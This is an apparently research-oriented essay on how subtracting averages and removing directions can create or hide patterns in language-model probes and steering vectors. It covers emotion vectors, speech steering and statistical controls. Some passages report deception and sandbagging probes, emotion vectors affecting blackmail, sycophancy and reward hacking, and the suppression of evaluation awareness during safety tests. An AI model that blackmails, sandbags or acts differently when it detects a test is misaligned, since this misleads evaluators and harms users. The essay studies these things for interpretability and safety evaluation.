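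The researchers asked a language model to describe each of these components and judge whether it would apply to new situations. Keeping the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUC to 0.881 for insider trading and 0.662 for sandbagging. Keeping the 19 with the most variance worked much less well. Keeping those the original probe relied on most also worked much less well, presumably because many of them encoded details of the role-playing scenarios. Choosing components with labelled examples from the new tasks gave AUCs of 0.929 and 0.832, so a better selection than the language model's could still improve sandbagging detection considerably. These results come from one model and one source of training data.

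A component that looks irrelevant can still improve prediction. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, discuss when researchers may interpret a decoder's weights. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* gives a simple example of such a component. Suppose one brain measurement equals a person's cognitive score minus their head motion, and another equals head motion alone. Adding the two gives the cognitive score exactly. The second measurement contains no information about cognition, but without it the prediction includes all the error from head motion.

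Removing a confound can also make a deception probe less accurate. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is deception plus length and the second is length alone. Let deception be 1 or -1, let length have a standard deviation of 2, and add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each coordinate. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels length and detects deception with an AUC of 0.98. If a researcher deletes the second coordinate because it encodes only length, the first coordinate alone gives an AUC of 0.75.

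The covariance between the activation and length points along (1, 1), because length affects both coordinates equally. Projecting out that direction preserves the difference between the coordinates, so the AUC stays at 0.98. The harm therefore comes from deleting a feature that cancels the nuisance, rather than deleting the direction along which the nuisance moves the activations. This is the earlier distinction between c and the weight vector Σ⁻¹c.

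A common way to interpret a decoder is to multiply its weights by the covariance of the data, as *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* does with brain recordings. In the deception example, the best weights are proportional to (1, -0.94), and multiplying them by the covariance gives a vector proportional to (1, 0). This correctly shows that only the first coordinate varies with deception, but it doesn't mean the probe would work as well without the second.

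### Removing what word associations predict

Researchers can also use removal to test what a successful probe has found. Earlier work showed that linear probes on Llama-2 could predict where places are and when historical figures died. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of this success could come from associations between words. Barenholtz used confound regression to remove whatever static word embeddings could predict about Llama-2's activations, then trained a new probe on what remained. The share of variance explained in latitude and longitude fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the embedding.

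Performance barely changed in two controls, one that removed the same amount of variance along random directions and one that repeated the regression with each embedding assigned to the wrong place. The drop in performance therefore came from removing what the embeddings and activations share. But this includes information about which country a place is in, which is deleted regardless of how the model acquired it or uses it.

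When Barenholtz instead regressed out country labels, the share of variance explained fell to 0.01 or less, but a new probe was better at ordering places within the same country. The correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The regression used each test place's own country label, which can cause the leakage described in the previous section. That leakage can't explain this gain, because a country-specific shift moves a linear probe's predictions for every place in the country equally and so can't change their order. Removing country differences made a weaker pattern easier for the probe to detect.

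Barenholtz also examined a proposed "pain" direction, which bears on whether a model represents pain separately from other kinds of distress. Its original cosines were only 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion, but the researchers who proposed it had subtracted control sentences that included fear and negative emotion. Rebuilding the directions against neutral sentences raised the cosines to 0.58 and 0.77. Static word embeddings showed the same pattern, so the apparent separation came largely from the choice of what to subtract.

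## What does removal change in steering vectors and steered behaviour?

The choice of what to subtract also matters for steering, because everything left in the vector is added to the model's activations. Centring doesn't change an ordinary difference of means, but many concepts have no obvious opposite to subtract. A researcher who wants a vector for fantasy stories or the emotion "nostalgic" has to choose a baseline, which affects what the vector represents.

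### Mean-centred steering vectors

The blog post *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023) argued for subtracting the model's average activation on ordinary text. It averaged GPT-2 XL's activations separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. To see what each average encoded, ojorgensen took its dot product with every token's output vector and listed the tokens with the highest scores. The three lists were almost identical, and all began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After ojorgensen subtracted the ordinary-text average, the fantasy list began with "Elven" and "warrior", and the science fiction list with "cosmic" and "interstellar".

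After ojorgensen subtracted the general average, the sports list was still vague, with words such as "swirling" and "clenched", because this hadn't removed what stories have in common. Subtracting the average of stories in several genres instead changed the list to words such as "applause", "spectators" and "scoreboard".

The post also gives a few examples of successful steering with such vectors, and ojorgensen calls the evidence anecdotal. The token lists are still fairly convincing, because subtracting the same average from all three vectors could not by itself have matched each list to its genre.

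### Anthropic's emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used a different baseline in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* to build vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 12 short stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted m, the average over all 171 emotions, from each emotion's average, x_e.

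They found that activations along these vectors sometimes changed for reasons unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, they ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, took enough of the top principal components to explain 50% of the variance, and projected those components out of the emotion vectors. With the components as the columns of B, the whole recipe is

v_e = (I - BBᵀ)(x_e - m)

Sofroniew and colleagues report that the projection smoothed some of the fluctuations from token to token, and that their qualitative findings also hold for the unprojected vectors. The smoothing is expected, because projecting components out of a probe vector has the same effect as projecting them out of the activations. The probe's reading therefore no longer responds to the largest variations in neutral text. The unprojected vectors still have the average, m, subtracted, so this check does not test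 the effect of that subtraction.

Similar emotions had similar vectors, and the vectors for pairs such as joy and sadness had negative cosine similarity. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, the first principal component of the 171 vectors correlated at 0.81 with rated valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the second at 0.66 with rated arousal (how intense it is).

To test how steering affects preferences, the researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, as used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector at the tokens that described an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the more positively a vector's reading correlated with the unsteered scores, the more steering with that vector raised scores (r = 0.85). The researchers also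 report that emotion vectors influenced how often the model resorted to blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

### What the processing could have produced

The negative cosines are weak evidence of how Claude represents emotions, because subtracting the average forces the 171 vectors to sum to zero. This turns two broad groups, such as pleasant and unpleasant emotions, into near-opposites even if they began with a high positive cosine. The zero point also depends on the word list. If the list contains more unpleasant emotions than pleasant ones, the average is itself somewhat unpleasant, and a neutral state gets a vector that points slightly towards the pleasant side. A "calm" vector made this way represents calm relative to the average of these 171 emotions, which may differ from calm relative to neutral text.

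Subtracting the average can't create the valence and arousal components, because principal component analysis subtracts it anyway. The projection could affect them, since it can remove a component that would otherwise have ranked first. But the same projection applies to every emotion and uses no human ratings, so it is unlikely to create a correlation of 0.81 with those ratings from vectors that contain no information about valence.

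Subtracting the average makes the emotion vectors sum to zero. For small changes, adding a vector v_e changes an activity's score by roughly g·v_e, where g is the score's gradient, so these effects also sum to zero. Unless they are all zero, some emotions must therefore raise the score and others must lower it. Rescaling every vector to the same length changes the size of each effect but not its sign. The same reasoning applies to the correlations between readings and scores.

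Finding that some emotions raised preferences while others lowered them is therefore uninformative. But the recipe didn't use the preferences, so it could not have determined that "blissful" would raise them and "hostile" would lower them. The match between correlations and steering effects is also evidence, though many of the 35 vectors are similar, so they provide fewer than 35 independent tests.

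### Valence recurs and arousal varies

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied the recipe to the version of Google's open model Gemma 2 27B without assistant training. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell generated 205,200 new ones with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The projection removed 18% of the vectors' variance and made little difference to the main results. The correlation with valence rose from 0.68 to 0.72, and the correlation with arousal rose from 0.62 to 0.67.

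Hollowell (2026) extended this to six Gemma 2 models in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested two other open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with stories that each model had written. The table gives the first component's correlation with valence and the second component's correlation with arousal. The last two rows show the highest values across layers.

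| Models tested | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Six Gemma 2 models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B, Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.72, 0.79 | 0.17, 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B, Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76, 0.83 | 0.45, 0.41 |

The valence component appears in every model and with every set of stories, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic's projection. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average for neutral texts from the average for each of 27 emotions, without projecting out any neutral components. In Llama 3.1-8B, the first component still correlated at up to 0.89 with the model's own valence ratings of the emotion words.

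Arousal depends much more on the stories. Van der Ben and colleagues found that switching from Apertus's stories to Gemma's more than doubled the correlation with arousal for Apertus-8B and nearly doubled it for Gemma-4-E4B, which suggests that the stories differ in how clearly they convey intensity. Arousal also depends on the set of emotions. Sun and colleagues found no single component that correlated with arousal above 0.54. When Hollowell repeated the Gemma analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, arousal was no longer on the second component in about two thirds of them, and the median correlation fell to 0.43.

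Part of this instability probably comes from looking at one component at a time. In Gemma 2 27B, the second component explains 13.4% of the variance and the third 11.6%. When two components are this close, a small change in the data can rotate them into each other. At one layer, the second component alone correlated with arousal at 0.41, while the best combination of the second and third reached 0.71. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, moving up one layer raised the second component's correlation from 0.50 to 0.66. A low correlation with the second component is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an arousal dimension. The correlation at the main layer matched Claude's, but Hollowell still doesn't count arousal as replicated, because the result did not hold across different sets of emotions and layers.

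### When the projection matters more

The projection had a much larger effect on vectors that Hollowell built from the models' embedding tables, which hold the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. In the four smaller Gemma 2 models, the first component's correlation with valence was 0.03 to 0.07 before the projection. Afterwards it was about 0.5 in all six models. The correlation with arousal fell in every model, from a range of 0.19–0.33 to 0.13–0.18.

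Removing a larger component probably revealed the valence correlation. The projection used only neutral dialogues and can't add information about valence to a vector, but it can remove a large component, such as one for word frequency or formatting, and leave valence as the largest remaining component. Hollowell did not test what the removed components contained. The arousal correlation may have fallen because the projection also removed some information about arousal, but none of the cleaned arousal correlations in the embedding tables was statistically significant, so there is little to explain.

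These results make it harder to interpret a pattern in Gemma-4-E4B. With Apertus's stories, the first component's correlation with valence peaked before the middle of the network, then fell almost to zero by layer 18. The overall geometry of the emotions stayed similar across layers, so the information about valence had probably not disappeared. Valence may have moved to a later component, or the neutral components removed at those layers may have contained some of it. Van der Ben and colleagues give their main results only for cleaned vectors. A comparison with uncleaned vectors would help to separate these explanations.

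They also had only nine stories per emotion, compared with Anthropic's 1,200. The sampling error of an average has covariance Σ/n, where Σ is the covariance across individual stories and n is the number of stories. If stories vary equally in both studies, the error variance is 133 times larger with nine stories. The error is greatest along the directions in which activations vary most, which are often the ones the projection removes. Projection may therefore matter more in small studies, partly because it removes sampling error.

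Centring can also change a conclusion about what training does to a model. Hollowell applied the same 171 uncleaned emotion vectors to the base and assistant versions of each Gemma 2 model while they processed neutral dialogues. The average readings for the 171 emotions correlated between the two versions at 0.997 or higher for every model size. After centring, which subtracts each version's average activation, the correlation was 0.95 for the 27B models and 0.83 for the 2B models, but -0.12 for the 9B models.

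The original agreement came largely from the average activations, which have similar cosines with the emotion vectors in both versions. The centred reading measures how dialogues differ from one another. In the 9B models, a few dimensions with very high variance caused the disagreement, so -0.12 may reflect those dimensions more than emotions. The uncentred result is more useful for checking whether training changed the model's typical emotional reading, but it could easily hide changes in how the model responds to particular dialogues.

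### Rescaling after removal

Removing components shortens a steering vector, and researchers often rescale it before adding it to the model. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, use the formula

h' = h + αv/|v|

where they set α as a multiple of the average length of the activations. This makes different vectors comparable in total size, but it also amplifies whatever the removal left behind.

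Suppose a removal takes away 95 of a vector's squared length of 100, leaving 3 of signal and 2 of noise. The noise share of the squared length rises from 2% to 40%. If the researcher then rescales the remainder to the original length, this multiplies both signal and noise by 1/√0.05, or about 4.5. Their ratio stays the same, but at the same α the model receives 4.5 times as much of each.

Rescaling a cleaned steering vector to its original length amplifies whatever remains, which can make the removal look better or worse than it is. If the cleaned vector steers more strongly, the removed part may have been irrelevant, and the improvement may come entirely from the amplified signal. If the cleaned vector makes the text incoherent, amplified noise may be the cause. To separate the effect of removal from that of rescaling, a researcher can also add the shortened vector without rescaling it,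 so that the remaining parts keep their original strength, and can test the original and cleaned vectors at several strengths.

For the emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B, the projection removed 18% of the squared length overall. Restoring the original length would lengthen what remains by a factor of only 1/√0.82, or about 1.10. If Claude's vectors are similar, rescaling after the projection can't explain much of the change in its preferences.

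The problem matters more when researchers remove a large part of a vector on purpose. Hiramatsu and colleagues treat steering vectors as mixtures of several concepts, citing an earlier finding that a "happiness" vector can make a model comply with harmful requests. To separate the concepts, they paired unsafe and safe responses with similar activations, then trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. They found that the overall "unsafe" vector contained components related to refusing requests, and that removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Because their formula restores the vector's length, the removal also strengthens every other component. For example, if the refusal components held half of the squared length, the rest would become 1.41 times as strong.

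### A shared direction in a speech model

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) shows that the effect of steering can depend heavily on the amount removed. Kuli built steering vectors for four emotions from recordings of ten speakers by subtracting the average activation for neutral speech. He used them to steer Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time, and scored the resulting speech with an emotion classifier. The "sad" vector worked well, but the "angry" and "surprise" vectors both made the speech sound happy more than anything else. Four random vectors of the same length had little effect on the scores for neutral and happy speech, so the shift towards happy speech was not a general result of disturbing the model.

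The vectors for angry, happy and surprise were very similar. To test whether this similarity came from the speakers, Kuli built one vector in each comparison from five speakers and the other from the remaining five. The cosines between different emotions fell by about a third, and Kuli attributes the lost similarity to shared speaker identity.

Splitting the speakers also lowered the cosine between two vectors for the same emotion, which would otherwise be 1. The cosine between the two angry vectors was 0.65, barely higher than the 0.60 between angry and surprise. For happy, it was 0.60 between the two happy vectors and 0.59 between happy and surprise. Changing the speakers thus changed an emotion's vector almost as much as changing the emotion did, so the lower cosines between different emotions don't mean that the emotions were more distinct than they had seemed.

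Kuli then tried to remove what the emotions shared. The shared direction s was the leading principal component of the four vectors, computed without centring them. The results for the "angry" vector, which Kuli always rescaled to the same length, were:

| Amount of the shared component removed | Score for angry | Score for happy | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.184 | 0.334 | 32.2% |
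| Half | 0.288 | 0.162 | 22.6% |
| All | 0.016 | at most 0.040 | 23.0% |

Removing half of the component made the speech sound more angry than happy for the first time, and also more intelligible. Removing all of it left a vector that produced almost no anger. Kuli concludes that the shared direction carries part of what makes angry speech sound angry. For surprise, removing half lowered the score from 0.139 to 0.044.

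After the full removal, the cosine between angry and happy changed from 0.69 to -0.56. Most of this reversal follows from the method. If x_i are the four unit vectors and r_i is what remains of each without its component along s, the definition of the leading component implies

Σ (x_i·s) r_i = 0

This is a weighted version of the centring identity. The weights are about 0.9 for angry, happy and surprise but only 0.245 in magnitude for sad, so the remainders of the first three must nearly sum to zero. Three vectors of equal length that sum to zero have pairwise cosines of -0.5, so the cosine of -0.56 is not evidence that Moshi represents anger and happiness as opposites.

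Rescaling adds to the difficulty because the full removal left only 12% to 21% of the squared length of these three vectors, so restoring their length multiplied the remainder by 2.2 to 2.9. Even when amplified this way, the remainder of the "angry" vector did not produce anger.

The activations did contain information about which of the three emotions was present. A linear probe at one of the steered layers identified the emotion with 68% accuracy on held-out speakers, compared with 33% for guessing. The differences of means captured little of this information. Removal can't add information that a vector lacks, so better estimates of the steering directions might help more than further cleaning.

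### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness could make a model's test results misleading, so safety researchers have a reason to suppress it during tests. They can find a direction for this awareness, remove it from the activations, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If harmful behaviour becomes more common, the edit may have revealed what the model does in ordinary use, or it may have created behaviour that would never occur there.

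The type of edit matters. Suppose the activation along the awareness direction u is usually 8 in tests and 3 in ordinary use. Projecting out u sets it to 0, a value the model may rarely meet in either situation. An edit that imitates ordinary use would set it to 3:

h' = h + (3 - u·h)u

Subtracting a steering vector of length 5 has the same effect on a typical test prompt, but subtracting a longer one would again move the activation outside its normal range.

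The direction can also contain things other than evaluation awareness. The probe described in the previous section responded mainly to the format of benchmark questions, so removing its direction might only make a prompt look less like a benchmark question to the model. Test scenarios may also be unusually tense or suspicious, which could mix some fear or calm into an awareness vector. Since the emotion vectors influenced blackmail and sycophancy in Claude, such a vector could change these behaviours directly.

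Comparing against random vectors, a common control, doesn't rule out such side effects. Suppose the awareness vector has a length of 5 and a cosine of 0.9 with the true awareness direction and 0.44 with the caution direction. Subtracting it lowers caution by 2.2. A random vector of the same length in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically changes caution by only about 0.08. If caution alone determines whether the model behaves harmfully, subtracting the awareness vector will still have a large effect on that behaviour, and subtracting the random vector will have almost none.

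Experiments by Sun and colleagues show that a side effect of this kind could be very large. They steered Llama along directions for valence and arousal. Raising arousal reduced the refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 87% to 5%. Lowering arousal raised the refusal rate on XSTest, another set of requests, from 8% to 86%. Nine control vectors in random directions had little effect. The drop in refusals is not a reason to think that raising arousal revealed how Llama behaves when it isn't being tested. Sun and colleagues suggest a simpler mechanism, that steering changes the probability of words such as "sorry" and "can't", which often begin refusals.

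Better controls would use vectors for caution, suspicion, arousal and formal style at the same strength. If one of them has the same effect as the awareness vector, the result isn't specific to awareness. But even a specific effect could be misleading, because awareness of a test may overlap with a judgement the model would also make in ordinary use. For example, a model may refuse a request in a test because the story behind it seems implausible. It might refuse a real user with harmful intentions for the same reason. An edit that removes suspicion in general would then make the model look more dangerous than it is.

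The most direct way to check the edit is to use a model whose ordinary behaviour the researchers already know. They could train a model to behave one way when a particular cue marks a test and another way when the cue is absent. If suppressing the model's awareness of being tested while the cue is present restores the second behaviour and leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged, the edit has worked in that model. This would be weaker evidence that the edit works in a model that learned to recognise tests by itself, because that model's awareness might depend on many cues and might not lie along one direction.

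For the same reason, if a model still behaves well after the edit, that does not show it is safe. Removing one direction can leave information the model can still use, such as a nonlinear trace or a cue earlier in the text. The result is more reassuring if researchers also show that the model can no longer distinguish the test from ordinary use.

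## How can one tell revealed structure from manufactured structure?

If researchers have trained a model to behave in a known way, they can check whether an edit recovers that behaviour. For most questions about activations, nobody knows the answer in advance, so researchers need indirect tests. Each test rules out only some of the ways processing can produce a false pattern.

### Null data in the same pipeline

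One can run the same processing on null data, which lack the structure in question, to see what the processing produces by itself. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao sorted a language model's tokens into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that looks for compact groups, and compared their compactness with that of randomly shuffled groups. On the full vocabulary, the real clusters scored 703 to 865 times better. He then clustered random points drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the real data. These points contained no linguistic structure, but their clusters still scored 458 to 769 times better than shuffled groups, so the real clusters' high scores were weak evidence of learned categories. Across his tests, the real data exceeded the Gaussian data by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.75.

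Shuffling was a poor comparison because k-means makes compact groups out of any cloud of points. If it splits a one-dimensional normal distribution in half, the variance within each half is 36% of the original variance, even though there are no clusters to find. Shuffled groups don't show this effect because they never go through the clustering step.

Abrahao warns that the Gaussian null is strict, because the covariance of the real data already reflects any real clusters. Suppose there are two real clusters, centred at 3 and -3, each with variance 1. Separating them reduces the variance from 10 to 1. Splitting a normal distribution with the same variance also reduces it, by a factor of 2.75. The reduction for the real clusters is therefore only 3.6 times that of the null, although the clusters produced the whole tenfold reduction. This makes the factor of 1.1 to 1.75 a lower bound on the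 learned structure.

A covariance-matched null can also become impossible to beat, as Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*. In Qwen2.5-7B, one coordinate held 59% of the variance, so random directions drawn to match the covariance nearly all lay along it. The 95th percentile of their absolute pairwise cosines was 0.995, so no real pair of directions could stand out. In OLMo-3, which had no such coordinate, the 95th percentile was 0.26. Standardising each coordinate usually fixes this problem. But in one test, standardising put the refusal direction's overlap with a set of moral directions above the controls, while projecting out the dominant coordinates put it below them. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that such a case needs a different prompt format or token position.

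### Dead salmons and random networks

Researchers can also randomise the network itself to test whether a result depends on anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests.

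The paper argues that interpretability has similar problems, since probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and comparing it with results from null networks. If b of B null networks score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

In one of its experiments, probes detected the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT much better than chance, but no layer's results were significantly better than those from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. This comparison measures what training added to the information already in the input, not whether BERT's activations contain information about sentiment. Even a random network passes on which words a review contains, and a probe can learn to use words such as "terrible".

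The null also has to suit the claim. The paper suggests, among other options, rotating all the activations at random, but a rotation leaves every cosine unchanged, so this null cannot distinguish a real opposition from a false one.

*The Dead Salmons* also responds to the objection that the field needs better methods, not more statistics, by arguing that many of the improved methods, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. It responds to those who judge an explanation by its practical usefulness that a usefulness benchmark without a null can still reward an artefact. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

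I find these replies convincing, but beating a random network is a weak test, as the paper itself says, and several incompatible explanations can pass it. For example, if two components each carry enough information to produce an answer, removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

### Removing random directions

When removing a direction changes a model's behaviour, the change may come from damage that any removal would cause. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical information from BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing random directions left it at 90%. Removing information about where phrases start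 had no harmful effect, although a probe could detect phrase starts with 85% accuracy.

Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection, deleted hundreds of directions for some properties. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests with more precise methods. The table gives BERT's word prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any removal.

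| Property removed | Iterative projection | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

In two of the three cases, the random control did more damage than iterative projection. For grammatical relations, the control removed 779 random directions, enough to delete all 768 of BERT's dimensions. The directions from iterative projection probably overlapped, so removing them deleted fewer dimensions. LEACE removed at most 45 directions and had a larger effect than the control every time.

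A random control with the same number of directions as the learned set can still carry much less of the activations' variance. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a learned direction held 1.6% to 4.8% of the variance, while random directions averaged 0.05% to 0.26%. For this reason, *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) also used random directions with nearly the same variance as the probe's direction. These lowered relative accuracy by at most 0.004. Controls also need more than one random draw, because *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that results vary widely between draws.

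Jiang also showed that removing a probe's direction often fails to remove the information. Suppose an activation stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second. In Jiang's experiments on small sequence models, retrained probes nearly always recovered their original accuracy. So if behaviour survives a removal, the researcher should check that a new probe fails before concluding that the behaviour doesn't depend on the information.

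Steering vectors need similar controls. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B and scaled every control to disturb the model's output on neutral text by the same amount. The vector had a larger effect than all 320 vectors in fully random directions, but such directions are easy to beat. For a stricter comparison, they rebuilt the vector 320 times, randomly reversing some of the contrasts between examples used to build it. Four of the rebuilt vectors had a larger effect than the original. However, a quarter of the rebuilt vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original, and those four had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93, so this stricter control often contained much of the direction being tested.

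### Planting known structure

Researchers can also add a known pattern to data and check whether the processing preserves it. *Auditing bipartite motif interpretations* (2026) searched for a wiring pattern in a synthetic network that contained it and in a matched network that did not. The z-score was 239 in the first network and -0.84 in the second, so the method found the pattern only where it existed.

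A failed positive control can keep researchers from mistaking a test's insensitivity for a lack of structure. Reblitz-Richardson found that, at the token where OLMo-3 decides whether to refuse a request, the overlap among known moral directions was below the 95th percentile for random directions. A low overlap between refusal and the moral directions at that token would therefore not have been evidence that they are unrelated.

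To test a claim about cosines, a researcher can insert pairs of artificial vectors with known cosines into the data and see what the pipeline returns. A pipeline that subtracts the average of only the two vectors returns -1 for every pair, whatever the known cosine, so it can't measure opposition. Inserting an artificial feature that overlaps with the nuisance can likewise show how much the removal hides.

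*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests recovery on synthetic activations with 16,384 known directions, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. But as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, success shows only that a method can recover structure from data generated in the chosen way. Planting patterns in real activations makes the test more realistic, but the model's own features may still differ in form from the planted ones.

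### Separate data and different amounts of removal

Estimating the nuisance from separate data prevents chance features of the test data from entering the correction. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied why small Pythia models complete a sentence with the wrong name at one stage of training. They replaced the output of certain attention heads, which move information between tokens, with an average from other prompts. Those prompts shared no names or sentence templates with the test prompts, so the average couldn't favour a name in the test. But separate data don't help if they contain the same contrast as the test data.

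Researchers should also vary which directions they remove. *DeGMatch* (2026) ranks training examples by how closely their gradients, which show how each example would change the model, match those for a target task. Rankings based on unrelated texts of similar length and difficulty had a correlation of about 0.87 with rankings based on the target texts. Removing the top 50 principal components reduced this to 0.28, while removing 50 random directions or components 51 to 100 left it at about 0.87. The leading components therefore caused the agreement. But the lower correlation doesn't show that the new ranking is better, because deleting useful information would also lower it.

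A result that stays the same across many settings can still be an artefact. Mean-centred vectors sum to zero, and they still do after any projection, so this constraint remains however many components researchers then remove. Researchers also have to vary the average they subtract.

### Predicting something outside the processed data

A pattern is more convincing if it predicts something that the processing couldn't have determined. *Position* (2026) recommends testing explanations on new inputs where the supposed mechanism still applies but competing shortcuts no longer work. Text edits that change only the nuisance are a simple example.

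*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used interventions to test such a prediction. Training a model on bad advice about one topic can make it misaligned on others. Before training, Nadaf found a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that distinguished reckless from careful speakers. Training on bad advice then made 27.7% of answers misaligned. Projecting out these directions throughout training reduced this to 0%, while projecting out the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model raised misalignment from 0% to as much as 45.4%.

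The algebra of extracting the directions could not have produced these effects. But the projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so it may have blocked something broader than misalignment. Nadaf also used only one random subspace and did not match its share of the activations to that of the extracted directions.

An intervention can change behaviour just by destroying information. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activation at a repeated name with one from a matched prompt, the model's preference for the correct name rose by 0.953. A random vector of the same length raised it by 0.920, so almost all of the improvement came from disrupting the original activation rather than from the content of the replacement.

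### What do results with and without removal show?

If a pattern appears both with and without removing a nuisance direction, the removal didn't create it. The 2017 consensus on brain imaging supported reporting both analyses. But agreement between them is weaker evidence if the removal changed very little, and the same confound could still produce the pattern in both.

A disagreement between two analyses doesn't show which one is wrong. In the earlier example of two looser clusters, mean-centring changed the cosine from 0.87 to -0.50. The cluster-specific parts of the vectors were perpendicular, so the negative cosine seemed to be an artefact of mean-centring.

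But one can also describe the same vectors by moving the midpoint between the two cluster parts into the shared part. The shared part then has a squared length of 21 instead of 20, and the cluster parts are exact opposites, each with a squared length of 1 instead of 2. Both descriptions give cosines of 0.87 and -0.50, and they differ only in where they put the neutral point. To choose between them, the researcher needs activations from neutral texts. The clusters are unrelated if those activations contain just the original shared part, and opposites if they lie halfway between the clusters.

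### A worked protocol for two opposite personas

Claims about opposite personas depend on this choice of neutral point. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports cosines of -0.41 to -0.55 between neuroticism and four other personality traits, and describes negative values as antagonistic. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine of -0.714 between "calm" and "careless", which were not designated as opposites.

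Suppose a researcher studies 40 personas, half restrained and half lively. After subtracting the average of all 40, they find a cosine of -0.68 between "cautious" and "playful" (the numbers are invented). They could test whether the two personas are opposites as follows.

1. Define the claim before computing more cosines. Here, "opposite" means that the two personas move activations in opposite directions from a neutral point, and that steering away from one produces the other. The default assistant is a natural neutral point. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) already uses it as one end of a persona direction, with the average of many roles at the other.

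2. Collect answers to the same questions from the default assistant, the 40 personas and 20 unrelated personas, such as a pirate. Split the questions in half. Estimate the cautious vector from one half and the playful vector from the other, each with its own baseline, because subtracting the same noisy baseline from both would push their cosine upwards. Also compare two estimates of the same persona. If their cosine is only 0.5, even perfect opposites would score only about -0.5.

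3. Compute the cosine with several baselines:

| Average subtracted | Cosine between cautious and playful |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| All 40 personas | -0.68 |
| Default assistant | 0.44 |
| Unrelated personas | about 0 |

These values arise if each persona's activation is the sum of four perpendicular parts: one shared by all texts (squared length 100), one shared by all personas (4), one for being restrained or lively (4), and one unique to that persona (1). The restrained and lively parts are also perpendicular to each other. The 0.44 comes from the part shared by all personas, and the -0.68 comes from subtracting the average of the two groups.

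4. Put null data through the same steps. Generate 40 random vectors with the covariance of the unrelated personas, so that a real opposition between cautious and playful can't enter the null. Standardise the coordinates first if one of them dominates. If the researcher chose this pair because it had the most negative cosine of all 780 pairs, they should also take the most negative pair from each null dataset.

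5. Plant pairs of personas with cosines of -0.8, 0 and 0.8 relative to the default assistant, and check that the pipeline recovers them. Then vary the number of neutral-text components removed, and compare each result with the removal of random subspaces that carry the same variance.

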